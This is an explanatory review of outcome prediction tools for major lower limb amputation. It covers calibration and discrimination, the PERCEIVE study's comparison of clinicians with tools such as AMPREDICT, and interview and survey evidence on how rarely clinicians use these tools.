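# How clinicians interpret and act on outcome prediction tools, and how to study whether clinician and tool do better together

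## What does an outcome prediction tool tell a clinician who is considering an amputation?

Major lower limb amputation is the removal of a leg below, through or above the knee. Surgeons amputate in people with arterial disease or diabetes when pain, ulcers, infection or gangrene have made the leg a burden or a danger. An outcome prediction tool is a formula, score or machine-learning model that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of a future outcome, such as dying within a month of the operation or walking on a prosthesis within a year. Researchers have published more than a dozen of these tools for amputation and have a fair idea of how accurate they are, but there is much less research on how clinicians use the predictions.

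### The decision

Most patients being considered for amputation have chronic limb-threatening ischaemia (a blood supply to the leg so poor that it causes pain at rest, ulcers or gangrene), diabetic foot disease, or both. *A Systematic Review and Narrative Synthesis of Risk Prediction Tools* (Preece, Dilaver and colleagues, 2021) lists four options: another attempt to restore blood flow (revascularisation), amputation, continued wound care, or palliation.

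Revascularisation is usually tried before amputation. *Delays to revascularization for patients with chronic limb-threatening ischaemia* covers 23,274 people who were admitted to hospital as emergencies between 2015 and 2019 and had a procedure on the leg. The first procedure was revascularisation for 75.7% and amputation for 24.3%. *Outcomes and use of healthcare resources after an intervention* counts from diagnosis instead. Of 4,252 people in Kent with newly diagnosed limb-threatening ischaemia, only 14% had any intervention within the study period, and 141 had a major amputation as their first. Amputation is rarer still at very old ages. Cutmore and Aitken (2022), in *Managing Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischaemia in Patients at the Extremes of Older Age*, discuss a cohort of 171 patients aged 90 or over, of whom five had a major amputation and more than half died within a year.

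Clinicians can err by amputating or by delaying amputation. Gwilym, Waldron and colleagues point out in *The PERCEIVE quantitative study* that some patients lose a leg in what turn out to be the last months of their lives, and that their relatives often regret the amputation. The same protocol describes younger patients, often with diabetes, whose chronic foot wounds keep them off their feet and who might walk and live better after an early amputation.

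The clinician also has to choose the level of the amputation. A below-knee amputation saves the knee joint, which helps with walking, but the wound has to heal in a leg with poor circulation. Published guidance on this choice is vague, and *Understanding the experience of veterans who require lower limb amputation* links that vagueness to large differences in practice between health systems.

The surgeon should make the decision with the patient and family, and anaesthetists, physiotherapists, specialist nurses and rehabilitation staff may also take part. PERCEIVE, an international observational study, asked professionals from four of these groups to predict death, serious complications and revision at 30 days, and death, revision and ambulation (walking with a prosthesis) at one year. Revision here means any return to theatre to treat the stump, whether to stop bleeding, repair soft tissue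 or amputate again. Wafi (2022) found that only half of 807 people in a regional rehabilitation service reached independent mobility on a prosthesis, even though someone had already judged them fit to refer. Preece and colleagues searched for tools up to March 2020 and found none that predicted quality of life, which may matter more to the patient than any of these outcomes.

The best figures are for death. Leatherby, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review, Meta-analysis, and Time to Event Analysis of Contemporary Mortality*, reviewed 140 recent studies and estimated mortality at 8.7% within 30 days, 28.9% within a year (95% confidence interval 25 to 32.9%) and 63.0% within five years. Median survival was 3.1 years. The one-year and five-year estimates rest on the 19 studies with usable survival curves, which had about 57,000 patients in total (56,999 in the paper's results, 59,999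 in its abstract). Moody, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term outcomes after major lower limb amputation*, included only studies of whole regions or countries and estimated 30-day mortality at 9.4%. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the rate in a new study population would plausibly fall, was 4.0 to 20.4%. Mortality was 5.5% after amputation below the knee and 10.9% after amputation above it.

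Moody and colleagues suggest that a clinician can start from that interval and place a patient with kidney failure or sepsis near the top and a healthier patient near the bottom. This is useful but slightly imprecise, because the interval describes how much average risk differs between populations, and a very sick patient's risk can easily exceed the highest national average.

Average mortality depends on the group of patients. Leatherby and colleagues found that 43.8% of patients had died one year after above-knee amputation and 25.2% one year after below-knee amputation. *Mortality and re-amputation rate of major amputations in diabetic foot disease* reports a cruder average of 20.2% for patients with diabetic foot disease. A man with diabetic foot disease who needs an above-knee amputation belongs to the 20.2% group, the 28.9% group and the 43.8% group, and none of the three figures is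 wrong. A prediction tool gives the clinician a less arbitrary way to choose the group.

### From a cohort to one patient's probability

*Mortality prediction following non-traumatic amputation of the lower extremity* (2019) presents AMPREDICT-Mortality, a tool for death within a year, and its construction is typical. The developers began with a cohort, American veterans with arterial disease or diabetes who had had a first amputation on one leg (some had lost only part of the foot). For each they had 33 candidate predictors and knew whether the patient was alive a year later. They set aside two of the five regions of the veterans' health service and used the 5,028 patients from the other three to fit a logistic regression, which has this form:

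$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here p is the probability of death, each x is a characteristic such as age or dialysis, and each b is a weight. The computer finds the weights that make the deaths and survivals in the cohort most probable. The developers used a stepdown procedure, in which they started with many predictors and dropped those that added little. This left amputation level, age, body mass index, race, functional status, heart failure, dialysis and three blood tests. For a new patient, the clinician enters these values, and the software adds up the weighted terms and converts the sum into a probability. A machine-learning model replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but it is also fitted to data from past patients and also produces a probability.

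The weights are easier to grasp as odds ratios. Namitokov, Bakhishev and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Severity and Systemic Inflammatory Indices as Predictors of In-Hospital Mortality*, fitted a small model to 184 amputations, major and minor, at one Russian hospital. Emergency surgery multiplied the odds of dying in hospital by 4.39. Suppose a patient would have a 10% risk if the operation were planned. The odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11; multiplied by 4.39 they become 0.49, which is a probability of 33%. But only 36 patients in that cohort died, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.83 to 10.55. With the lower value the same patient's risk is 17%, with the upper one 54%. A calculator that displayed only "33%" would hide all of that. (The paper also gives an odds ratio of 0.63 for each standard-deviation *decrease* in haemoglobin. Taken literally, anaemia would protect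 the patient. The text has it the other way round, so the label is presumably a slip, but anyone coding a calculator from that table would build the slip in.)

A model tends to perform better on the patients used to fit it than on new ones, so the developers of AMPREDICT-Mortality tested theirs on 2,140 patients from regions they had set aside. They call this external validation, and it is better than none. But both groups of patients came from the same health service, and Preece and colleagues warn that veterans' databases contain very few women.

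### What a figure of 20% means

Suppose the tool gives a patient a 20% risk of dying within a year. This means that about 20 in 100 patients with the same recorded features died within a year, given the treatment such patients received in the cohort. This patient's outcome can't show whether the figure was right, because both survival and death are compatible with a 20% risk. Checking the figure requires outcomes from many similar patients.

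Two patients with the same recorded features may differ in ways the database left out. For example, one may have a daughter at home and strong arms, while the other has stopped eating. A tool that included these differences as predictors would give the two patients different probabilities, and both it and the original tool could be correct about their own groups. The 20% therefore depends on which predictors the tool uses, unlike a haemoglobin level, which a good enough instrument could measure in the patient. With ten predictors, the cohort may also include nobody with this exact combination, in which case the model estimates the probability by assuming that the predictors' weights add up.

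The clinician also has to know what event the 20% refers to. AMPREDICT has a companion model for re-amputation at the same or a higher level, which excludes returns to theatre for bleeding, though these count as revision in PERCEIVE. According to Preece and colleagues, the BLARt, a British tool for mobility after amputation, groups patients who have died with survivors who do not walk, so a surgeon would be wrong to read its output as the chance that a *survivor* will be unable to walk.

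Predictions can also become outdated as practice changes. Earlier meta-analyses found one-year mortality between 33.7 and 47.9%, well above the 28.9% found by Leatherby and colleagues. They suggest that care around the operation may have improved, but also that surgeons may now send more dying patients to palliative care instead of operating. The second change would lower mortality after amputation without any patient living longer. In either case, a tool built on older cohorts would tend to overstate the risk. A high predicted risk can also lower the patient's actual risk if clinicians respond with closer monitoring.

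The most common misreading is probably to take a predicted risk after treatment as showing whether to treat. Cardiff University's *PERCEIVE* summary centres on a patient who asks what is likely to happen with the amputation and without it. AMPREDICT-Mortality can help only with the first part, since everyone in its cohort had an amputation. Suppose it predicts a 20% risk of death after surgery. That is a strong argument for operating if 60% of similar patients die when they keep the leg, but it may be an argument against operating if only 15% do.

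Comparing the tool's figure with the death rate of patients who had some other treatment does not solve the problem, because clinicians chose those treatments for reasons that also affect survival. In *Management of Acute Lower Limb Ischemia Without Surgical Revascularization*, a study of sudden loss of blood flow to the leg, the main reasons for choosing palliative care were old age, multiple advanced illnesses and severe heart failure. Such patients would die sooner whatever their treatment. Among the patients in their nineties that Cutmore and Aitken discuss, one-year mortality was 82% where the surgeons had not considered saving the limb and 42% where they had. It would be wrong to credit the whole gap to treatment.

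The AMPREDICT Decision Support Tool, a web page described in *The Development and Usability of the AMPREDICT Decision Support Tool* (2021), calculates the risks of death and re-amputation and the chance of independent mobility for each amputation level. If a clinician switches the entry from "above knee" to "below knee", the drop in predicted mortality does not show how much safer the lower operation would be for that patient. Surgeons may go above the knee because the circulation is worse or the patient is frailer. The model adjusts for dialysis, heart failure and whatever else is in the database, but it cannot adjust for what the surgeon saw and nobody entered. Part of the difference may well come from the operation itself, but to find out how much, researchers need a randomised trial, or an analysis designed from the start to compare treatments, with assumptions of its own.

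### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Accuracy includes both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the C-statistic, which for mortality is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

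In a hypothetical group of ten patients, five look fairly well and five look ill. Four die within a year, one who looked fairly well and three who looked ill.

| | Prediction for the five who look well (1 dies) | Prediction for the five who look ill (3 die) | C-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 20% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Tool B | 50% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Same figure for everyone | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

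Four deaths and six survivors make 24 pairs. Under both tools, the patient who died has the higher prediction in 12 pairs and the lower one in 2. The other 10 are ties and count half, so the C-statistic is 17/24, or 0.71. Tool A is also calibrated, since one in five of the patients given a 20% risk died, and three in five of those given 60%. Tool B ranks the patients in the same order but overstates every risk by 30 percentage points. A surgeon who used it might dissuade a fairly well patient from an operation by quoting a 50% risk that should have been 20%. Tool B even has a worse Brier score than giving every patient the average risk.

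Real tools can overestimate risk, as Tool B does. In *Short term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, the 30-day results of PERCEIVE, three tools ranked patients by risk of death slightly better than the professionals did, but two of the three significantly overestimated the risk. Calibration can also differ between calculators at the same hospital. *Surgical risk calculators in veterans following lower extremity amputation* (Buckner, Cabot and colleagues) compared four calculators' predictions with the actual 30-day mortality at a single veterans' institution. Two came close, and two predicted too many deaths. Someone with local data can turn Tool B into Tool A by subtracting 30 points from its predictions, but no such shift will fix a tool that ranks patients badly.

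Researchers often summarise calibration with a slope and an intercept, which are ideally 1 and 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In its validation sample, AMPREDICT-Mortality had a C-statistic of 0.76 and very good calibration, with a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of 0.02. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated for a particular group. The O&P EDGE's *Mobility Predictors Less Accurate for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Amputees* (2025) reports a study in which models of walking after amputation gave overly optimistic predictions for poorer patients.

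The C-statistic and the Brier score are hard to interpret without knowing which patients they were measured on. The C-statistic rises when patients differ widely, because fit and frail people are easy to tell apart. Preece and colleagues think this inflated the BLARt's surprisingly high C-statistic of 0.94. The Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. With 30-day mortality at 9.4%, a tool that gave every patient a 9.4% risk would score 0.085, which looks far better than Tool A's 0.20, but it would be useless for telling one patient from another. Calibration matters most in a conversation with one patient, because the patient hears a probability rather than a ranking. Yet Gwilym and colleagues observe that studies of surgical prediction have relied heavily on the C-statistic and often neglected other measures.

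### Accuracy, trust, reliance and benefit

Suppose a surgeon estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year at 40%, then sees that a tool estimates it at 20%. Researchers can determine whether the tool is accurate by comparing its predictions with outcomes in many patients' records, without involving clinicians.

Trust is an attitude, the surgeon's belief that the tool's output can be depended on, and researchers learn about it mostly by asking. Reliance is behaviour, and it is measured by how far the surgeon's judgement or decision moves towards the tool's output. Trust and reliance don't always match. A surgeon who calls the tool worthless may still lower an estimate from 40% to 30% after seeing its output, while one who praises the tool may not change the estimate at all. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is the better guide and not otherwise. A surgeon is right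 to stay near 40% after learning that the patient has a cancer the tool has no entry for, but not if the 40% came from one bad case last month.

Even an accurate tool that the surgeon trusts may not help the patient. The surgeon may adopt the tool's estimate of 20% but would have amputated at 40% as well, so nothing changes for the patient. Or the lower figure may persuade a hesitant patient to have an operation that leaves her alive but miserable. Accuracy studies cannot detect either result. Researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians had the tool with similar patients whose clinicians did not, on outcomes the patients care about.

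The surgeon can see the patient and the tool draws on data from thousands of earlier patients, so there is some reason to hope that their errors differ and that the two together would predict better than either alone, which is called complementarity. A tool can improve a clinician's predictions without complementarity if the two together still predict worse than the tool alone.

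## How accurately do clinicians and tools predict what follows an amputation?

PERCEIVE was the first study to measure how accurately clinicians predict the outcomes of an amputation, and it tested published tools on the same cohort. The 30-day results came out in 2022. *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* (Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the one-year outcomes.

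### How PERCEIVE collected its predictions

Between October 2020 and May 2021, teams at 38 hospitals enrolled 537 adults having a major amputation because of poor circulation, diabetes or both. Two thirds of the patients were in the UK. Their median age was 68, four in five were men, and about half had the amputation below the knee.

Before the operation, surgeons and anaesthetists gave the patient's risk of death as a percentage, either aloud or by marking a scale from 0 to 100. Surgeons also estimated the risk of revision this way. For ambulation, surgeons, physiotherapists and vascular nurse practitioners chose one of four categories: bedbound or chairbound, wheelchair only, a prosthesis for standing and transfers only, or walking on a prosthesis. Several clinicians could make predictions for the same patient, each working independently. The researchers calculated the tools' predictions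 from the patients' records.

Clinicians in PERCEIVE made a prediction only if they knew the patient well enough and would have been happy to give one in ordinary practice. Of the 537 patients, 476 had at least one prediction. This selection probably makes the clinicians look slightly more accurate than they are, since the patients they found hardest to judge may be missing. Every patient had an amputation, so the study can't show how well clinicians predict outcomes for patients who keep the leg.

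### The results

The table gives the C-statistics from both papers.

| Outcome | Clinicians | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Death, 30 days | 0.758 | 0.789, 0.774 and 0.773; all others below the clinicians |
| Revision, 30 days | 0.756 | 0.679 |
| Serious complications, 30 days | 0.616 | 0.520 |
| Death, 1 year | 0.715 | 0.755, 0.717 and 0.646 |
| Revision, 1 year | 0.627 | 0.545 |
| Ambulation, 1 year | 0.662 | 0.688 and 0.667 |

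At 30 days, clinicians did well against the tools. Three tools predicted death slightly better, but Vascular News, in *"Experience matters" when predicting patient outcomes following major lower limb amputation*, reported 11 mortality tools in the early data, and the best few of 11 will look good partly by luck. In *Short term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, SORT version 2, which includes the clinician's own estimate, performed best overall.

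At 30 days, the clinicians' main error was overestimating risk. Their average predicted risk of death was 1.9 times the observed rate, and they also overestimated revision and complications. PERCEIVE's consultant surgeons were better than its trainee surgeons at distinguishing which patients would die within 30 days, with C-statistics of 0.79 and 0.70 respectively (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*). Vascular News attributes 20 of the 52 early deaths to COVID-19, which makes these results harder to interpret, but the clinicians overestimated mortality even with those deaths included.

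By one year, 141 of the 496 patients with complete data had died (28.4%) and 53 had undergone a revision (10.7%). Only 125 of 495 (25.3%) were walking on a prosthesis. The clinicians ranked patients by risk of death and revision less accurately at one year than in their shorter-term predictions, but they overestimated death by less, about 20% on average.

### Did two tools outperform the clinicians?

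Gwilym and colleagues conclude that two tools "outperformed" clinicians in predicting death within a year, on discrimination, calibration and overall performance. The tools are AMPREDICT-Mortality, the veterans' tool described earlier, and a New Zealand tool for vascular surgery developed from data on 21,597 patients.

The evidence that the tools discriminate better than clinicians is weak. AMPREDICT-Mortality had a C-statistic of 0.755 (95% confidence interval 0.688 to 0.822), compared with 0.715 (0.679 to 0.750) for clinicians. Treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 0.04, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.12, which includes zero. The New Zealand tool scored 0.717, which was 0.002 higher than clinicians as a whole but slightly lower than consultant surgeons (0.725).

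The clinicians and the tools were also assessed on different sets of patients. The clinicians' figure comes from 919 predictions about 482 patients, so a patient assessed by three clinicians counts three times. The tools' figures come from patients whose records contained every predictor. AMPREDICT-Mortality has a wider interval than the New Zealand tool, which suggests that missing values excluded more patients from its analysis. A fair test would compare the clinicians' and the tool's predictions for the same patients. Gwilym and colleagues planned in their protocol to compare C-statistics with DeLong's test, which allows such a comparison, but the one-year article reports only a separate interval for each C-statistic.

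The evidence on calibration is better. The calibration slope was 1.040 for AMPREDICT-Mortality and 0.927 for the New Zealand tool, but only 0.549 for the clinicians, whose predictions were much too extreme.

The clinicians and the two tools were much closer in the size of their average error. The clinicians' average prediction was about 20% too high, while the tools' were 17% and 15% too low. COVID-19 might account for the tools' error, since their developers used data from before the pandemic and the disease caused 25 of the 141 deaths. Without those deaths, one-year mortality would have been about 23%, close to the tools' average predictions. This may be a coincidence, because excluding infected patients slightly improved the tools' discrimination but changed little else.

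The Brier scores were 0.200 for the clinicians, 0.158 for AMPREDICT-Mortality and 0.178 for the New Zealand tool. Giving every patient the cohort's average risk of 28.4%, which nobody knows beforehand, would have scored 0.203. The clinicians could tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but their percentages were so far off that they scored hardly better than this. Part of AMPREDICT-Mortality's lead could come from a lower death rate among the patients with complete records, but the results were similar when the researchers filled in missing values with the worst case, so this is less of a concern.

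Not every tool predicts well enough to recommend. A third tool also comes from New Zealand, but its developers used data on 270,105 patients having many kinds of surgery. Its C-statistic was 0.646, and it predicted only about a fifth of the deaths that occurred.

### What a clinician's 50% was worth

The published slope and intercept make it possible to translate a clinician's prediction into the frequency observed among such patients. If p is the clinician's prediction and q the observed frequency, then

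$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = -0.533 + 0.549\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This assumes that the researchers fitted the two numbers together, which is usual, though the article does not state it. For a prediction of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the right-hand side is −0.533, which corresponds to odds of 0.59, or a probability of 37%. For a prediction of 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386, so the right-hand side is 0.549 × 1.386 − 0.533 = 0.228, which corresponds to a probability of 56%.

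The same calculation works for the tools, with their own slopes and intercepts (0.333 for AMPREDICT-Mortality and 0.175 for the New Zealand tool).

| Predicted risk of death within a year | Observed, when a clinician predicted it | Observed, when AMPREDICT-Mortality predicted it | Observed, when the New Zealand vascular tool predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
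| 50% | 37% | 58% | 54% |
| 80% | 56% | 86% | 81% |

A patient whose surgeon puts the risk of death at 80% may well decide against the operation, yet about 44% of such patients were alive a year later. The fitted curve suggests that clinicians were too pessimistic when they predicted a risk above roughly 23% and too optimistic when they predicted a lower one. A surgeon who had read only that surgeons overestimate risk, and so lowered every prediction, would make the predictions for the healthiest patients less accurate.

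The curve describes the clinicians as a group, and an individual surgeon's curve could be quite different. The article gives no confidence intervals for the slope or intercept, so the second digit of these percentages means little. Correcting the clinicians' predictions this way would improve their calibration but not their C-statistic.

Surgeons in other specialties make similar errors. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons’ perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) covered 27 studies with 20,898 patients and found that surgeons nearly always overestimated mortality. It lists one exception, but according to its own table, surgeons in that study predicted 44.9% mortality and 20.4% of patients died. In the largest study, of 5,099 heart patients, surgeons predicted an average mortality of 5.6% and the tool predicted 4.3%, while 3.3% of patients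 died. Tools had the higher C-statistic for death in six of seven comparisons. Surgeons did better than the tools in three of five comparisons for complications, but predicted long-term outcomes poorly, with C-statistics between 0.51 and 0.75.

Yang and colleagues updated the evidence with 34 studies of 33,657 patients. In all nine studies of death after surgery, at least one tool ranked patients by risk better than the surgeons did. Where tools were better, the C-statistic was higher by an average of 0.05, close to AMPREDICT-Mortality's gain of 0.04 in PERCEIVE. Testing several tools in one study makes it more likely that at least one will outperform the surgeons, but the finding was consistent, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the nine studies.

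Gwilym and colleagues suggest that surgeons are pessimistic because they remember an early death or a second operation vividly and so overestimate how common these events are. This would fit the larger overestimate at 30 days, but PERCEIVE did not test it. They also point out that surgeons often stop seeing amputation patients once the wound has healed, before anyone fits a prosthesis, and so never learn whether their predictions about walking were right. There is some evidence that feedback helps. In a 2017 study by Woodfield, which Yang and colleagues include, surgeons predicted complications for one set of patients, learned the outcomes, and then made predictions for a second set. Their C-statistic rose from 0.78 for the first set to 0.90 for the second.

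### Revision and walking

Neither clinicians nor tools predicted revision at one year accurately. The surgeons had a Brier score of 0.151 and the only tool, AMPREDICT's re-amputation model, scored 0.128. Both were worse than the score of about 0.095 that would result from giving every patient the average risk of 10.7%. Revision is hard to predict partly because it depends on a decision to operate as well as on the patient's need for it. One surgeon may operate on a wound that another would leave alone, and a patient who needs a revision may by then be too ill to have it, or may refuse.

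According to the paper's summary, the two tools predicted walking "marginally" better than clinicians did. The tools' C-statistics were 0.688 and 0.667, compared with 0.662 for all clinicians together. Physiotherapists and nurse practitioners scored 0.692, higher than both tools, while trainee surgeons scored 0.616 and brought the clinicians' average down. On this evidence, a hospital with an experienced physiotherapist would gain little from either tool.

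One of the two tools, the BLARt, had a C-statistic of 0.69 at best in PERCEIVE, down from 0.94 in earlier work. The other, AMPREDICT's mobility model, was also badly calibrated, with a slope of 0.318 and an intercept of −0.775. By the formula above, about 42% of patients with a predicted 80% chance of walking would have walked.

The developers of AMPREDICT objected to how PERCEIVE tested their models of mobility and re-amputation. Norvell, Henderson and Czerniecki (2024), in *Comment on: Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, argue that several predictors, including education and patients' own ratings of their health, appeared to be missing or measured differently. Their mobility model predicts a detailed score of what a person can do on a prosthesis, whereas PERCEIVE used broad grades. The model also applies only to people who survive the year, but PERCEIVE had mobility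 data on 489 patients even though only 355 had survived.

In their *Author response*, Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues (2024) accept part of this criticism. They had not collected data on education or self-rated health, and had entered the worst value of each for every patient. They had also included people who died, though limiting the analysis to survivors made the models perform slightly worse. Their main defence is that clinicians will use a tool in new countries, with whatever data they have, so a validation that copies the original study exactly is not enough.

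PERCEIVE entered the worst value for the missing predictors in every patient, so those predictors could not help to rank patients. The study therefore can't show that the mobility model fails when clinicians use it as its developers intended. But entering the worst value should have lowered the predicted chance of walking, and the model still predicted too much walking. The missing predictors are therefore unlikely to explain the overprediction, although the pandemic's disruption of rehabilitation might.

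Norvell and his colleagues objected that only 190 patients seemed to have data on revision (re-amputation), and the reply doesn't address this. The article reports that surgeons made 562 predictions of revision for those 190 patients, and nearly the same number of predictions of death, 567, for up to 482 patients. The figure of 190 seems more likely to be a misprint than the result of losing more than half the cohort.

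These letters do not dispute the result for AMPREDICT-Mortality, the best-supported tool for predicting death within a year. A later validation adds less than its conclusion suggests. *Evaluating the Prognostic Accuracy of AMPREDICT in Predicting 1-Year Mortality* (Rudio, Philips and colleagues, 2025) applied the tool to 267 veterans who had amputations in Los Angeles between 2000 and 2020, and concluded that it was reliable. The abstract supports this with P values of 0.0002 for above-knee and 0.0017 for below-knee amputation, from tests that compared group means. If the groups were patients who died and patients who survived, a small P value means that the tool gave higher risks, on average, to those who died. That is evidence of discrimination, but a tool that predicted twice the true risk for every patient could also produce small P values. The patients also came from the health system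 where the tool was developed, and some may have been in the original cohort.

In 2025, Namitokov and colleagues published a Russian model of death in hospital. Its C-statistic was 0.80 in the hospital where they developed it, but that figure could fall a long way elsewhere, as the BLARt's did. Calibration is even more likely to suffer when a tool is used in a new place. Moody and colleagues found that 30-day mortality varies widely between populations, so a tool that suits a country with few deaths will be badly wrong in one with many unless someone adjusts it.

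### The clinicians who used a tool

PERCEIVE allowed clinicians who routinely used a prediction tool to consult it before making their own prediction, and recorded which tool they used. Two groups used tools often enough to analyse: anaesthetists predicting death, and physiotherapists and nurse practitioners predicting ambulation.

Anaesthetists who used a tool discriminated slightly better than those who did not, with a C-statistic of 0.755 against 0.703. The difference appeared among both consultants (0.793 against 0.712) and trainees (0.718 against 0.680). But trainees who used a tool were much worse calibrated than trainees who did not, while consultants were similarly calibrated whether or not they used one. For ambulation, physiotherapists and nurse practitioners who used a tool, nearly always the BLARt, discriminated less well than those who did not, with a C-statistic of 0.640 against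 0.695.

There are too few predictions here to show that experienced clinicians know how to use a tool while trainees copy whatever it displays. Trainee anaesthetists made only 24 predictions with a tool, and about seven of those patients died if their death rate matched the rest of the cohort's. The confidence interval for the trainees' C-statistic runs from 0.514, almost chance, to 0.923. Even for all anaesthetists together, the difference in C-statistic between users and non-users could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.20. The group's exact size is also uncertain, because the article counts 57 anaesthetists' predictions with a tool, but its figures by grade add up to 51.

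The clinicians also chose whether to use a tool, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Careful anaesthetists may be more likely to use one, and might have predicted better than their colleagues even without it. A trainee may use a tool only for puzzling patients, which would make tool users look less accurate. If most of the users worked in a few hospitals, the comparison could reflect the mix of patients there. Gwilym and colleagues labelled these comparisons exploratory in their protocol.

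The tools themselves may explain some of the pattern. Anaesthetists usually chose Vascular POSSUM, a score for vascular operations in general, and Gwilym and colleagues think this lack of specificity may have harmed calibration. Another possibility, which they do not raise, is that the score covers too short a period. POSSUM scores estimate the risk of death soon after an operation, which is lower than the risk over a year, so an anaesthetist who let one influence a one-year prediction would be too optimistic. Consistent with this, anaesthetists who used a tool underestimated one-year mortality by about 18%, whereas the others overestimated it by about 15%. The BLARt predicted poorly in this cohort, so following it closely would not have helped.

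Gwilym and colleagues suggest that the difference between trainees and consultants may arise because some clinicians take a tool's output as an accurate prediction, while others use it to complement their own intuition. PERCEIVE cannot test this because it recorded only one prediction per clinician for each outcome, made after the clinician had consulted a tool, if they used one. To tell whether a trainee adopted, adjusted or ignored the tool's figure, the researchers would have needed that figure and the trainee's estimate before seeing it. They call for research into how clinicians interpret and use these tools in practice.

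## Do the clinicians who decide about amputations use these tools?

Professionals made minimal use of prediction tools, according to *Challenges in shared decision-making about major lower limb amputation* (Prout, Waldron and colleagues, 2026), the interview study that ran alongside PERCEIVE. The researchers interviewed 20 professionals (eight of them surgeons) and 18 patients at three hospitals in Wales and England between 2020 and 2022.

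The PERCEIVE cohort shows how often clinicians use these tools, which twenty interviews can't. Anaesthetists reported using a tool for about 15% of their predictions of death within a year, and physiotherapists and nurse practitioners reported using one for 18% of their predictions of ambulation. Surgeons used tools too rarely for Gwilym and colleagues to analyse.

Use is also low in other kinds of surgery. In *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (2020), Wong, Harris and colleagues asked teams at 274 hospitals in the UK, Australia and New Zealand how they had estimated each surgical patient's risk of death. The teams had used judgement alone in most cases (88.7% according to the abstract, 78.9% according to the results). *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools* (Pradhan, Dyas and colleagues, 2022) surveyed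 120 American surgeons and trainees. Only 20.8% used online risk calculators most or all of the time, while 72.5% relied on prior experience that often.

### The tools each profession named

Anaesthetists were the most likely to use a tool. One knew of nothing specific to vascular amputation, but mentioned the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which estimates the risk of death within 30 days of an operation, for patients they considered high-risk. They chose the anaesthetic using SORT and a discussion with the surgeon about the patient's medication. Another anaesthetist recommended QRISK, which estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, for discussing illness, death and the return to normal activities. QRISK is an odd choice for this because it doesn't predict survival or mobility after surgery.

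Only a minority of surgeons used a tool. Prout and colleagues give the example of Vascular POSSUM, which one surgeon considered well validated, easy to find online and helpful for predicting major complications and death within 30 days. Another surgeon said that the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator required first talking with the patient about quality and length of life. One surgeon knew of no adequate tool for predicting mobility.

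Several physiotherapists used the BLARt to predict whether a patient would use a prosthesis. They also named the SIGAM mobility scale, but it grades what an amputee can already do, and PERCEIVE used it to record outcomes. The vascular nurses used no tools. One doubted the tools were trustworthy, and another thought rehabilitation consultants used them, though probably not before the amputation.

The published findings don't mention anyone using AMPREDICT-Mortality or the New Zealand vascular tool, which did best in PERCEIVE at predicting death within a year. The interviewees could not have known this result, because it came out in 2024, after the interviews had ended.

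### Experience against tools

Most surgeons gave their own experience priority over tools, although some thought the two should be used together. Their preference was reasonable for predicting deaths soon after surgery, since most tools did worse than the clinicians in PERCEIVE. In surgery generally, Wong and colleagues found that clinical judgement predicted death within 30 days about as well as the best tool, SORT. The C-statistics were 0.89 for judgement and 0.90 for SORT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

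But good judgement need not come from long experience. Although PERCEIVE's consultant surgeons discriminated better than trainees at 30 days, the two groups' C-statistics for death within a year were almost the same (0.725 and 0.716). Both groups' percentages were too extreme, with calibration slopes of 0.543 for consultants and 0.570 for trainees. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* reports something similar from intensive care, where junior doctors ranked 961 patients by their chance of surviving 28 days at least as well as senior doctors did. Staff there overestimated the risk of death in high-risk patients by about 20 percentage points. Experience may improve surgeons' decisions in other ways, but these studies give little sign that it makes their percentages more accurate.

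Some surgeons told Prout and colleagues that their predictions must be accurate because few of their patients died. Others cited national registry data showing that their results were better than average. But good results are not evidence of accurate prediction. A surgeon who gives every patient a 30% risk of death and loses 5% of them has good results but greatly overestimates the risk.

### Doubts about validation and group risks

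Several surgeons and anaesthetists and a rehabilitation geriatrician had little trust in the tools. One surgeon called the figures "best guesses" but would use a tool that others had shown to work well. This was a fair position at the time, because Gwilym and colleagues had warned in PERCEIVE's protocol that most amputation tools needed validation in independent cohorts before routine use.

PERCEIVE has since tested many of them, so the objection is now weak for predictions of death within a year, but it is still strong for predictions of revision. It also applies to the BLARt, the tool the physiotherapists used.

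Better evidence may not be enough to get surgeons to use the tools. In the survey by Pradhan and colleagues, 59% called trust in accuracy a moderate or significant barrier, but slightly more said the same of the time a calculator takes (66%) and its absence from the electronic record (62%). The professionals whom Prout and colleagues interviewed complained of too little time for shared decision-making, but the paper doesn't list time among their reasons for avoiding tools. Clinicians may only notice how long a tool takes once they have tried to use one on a busy ward.

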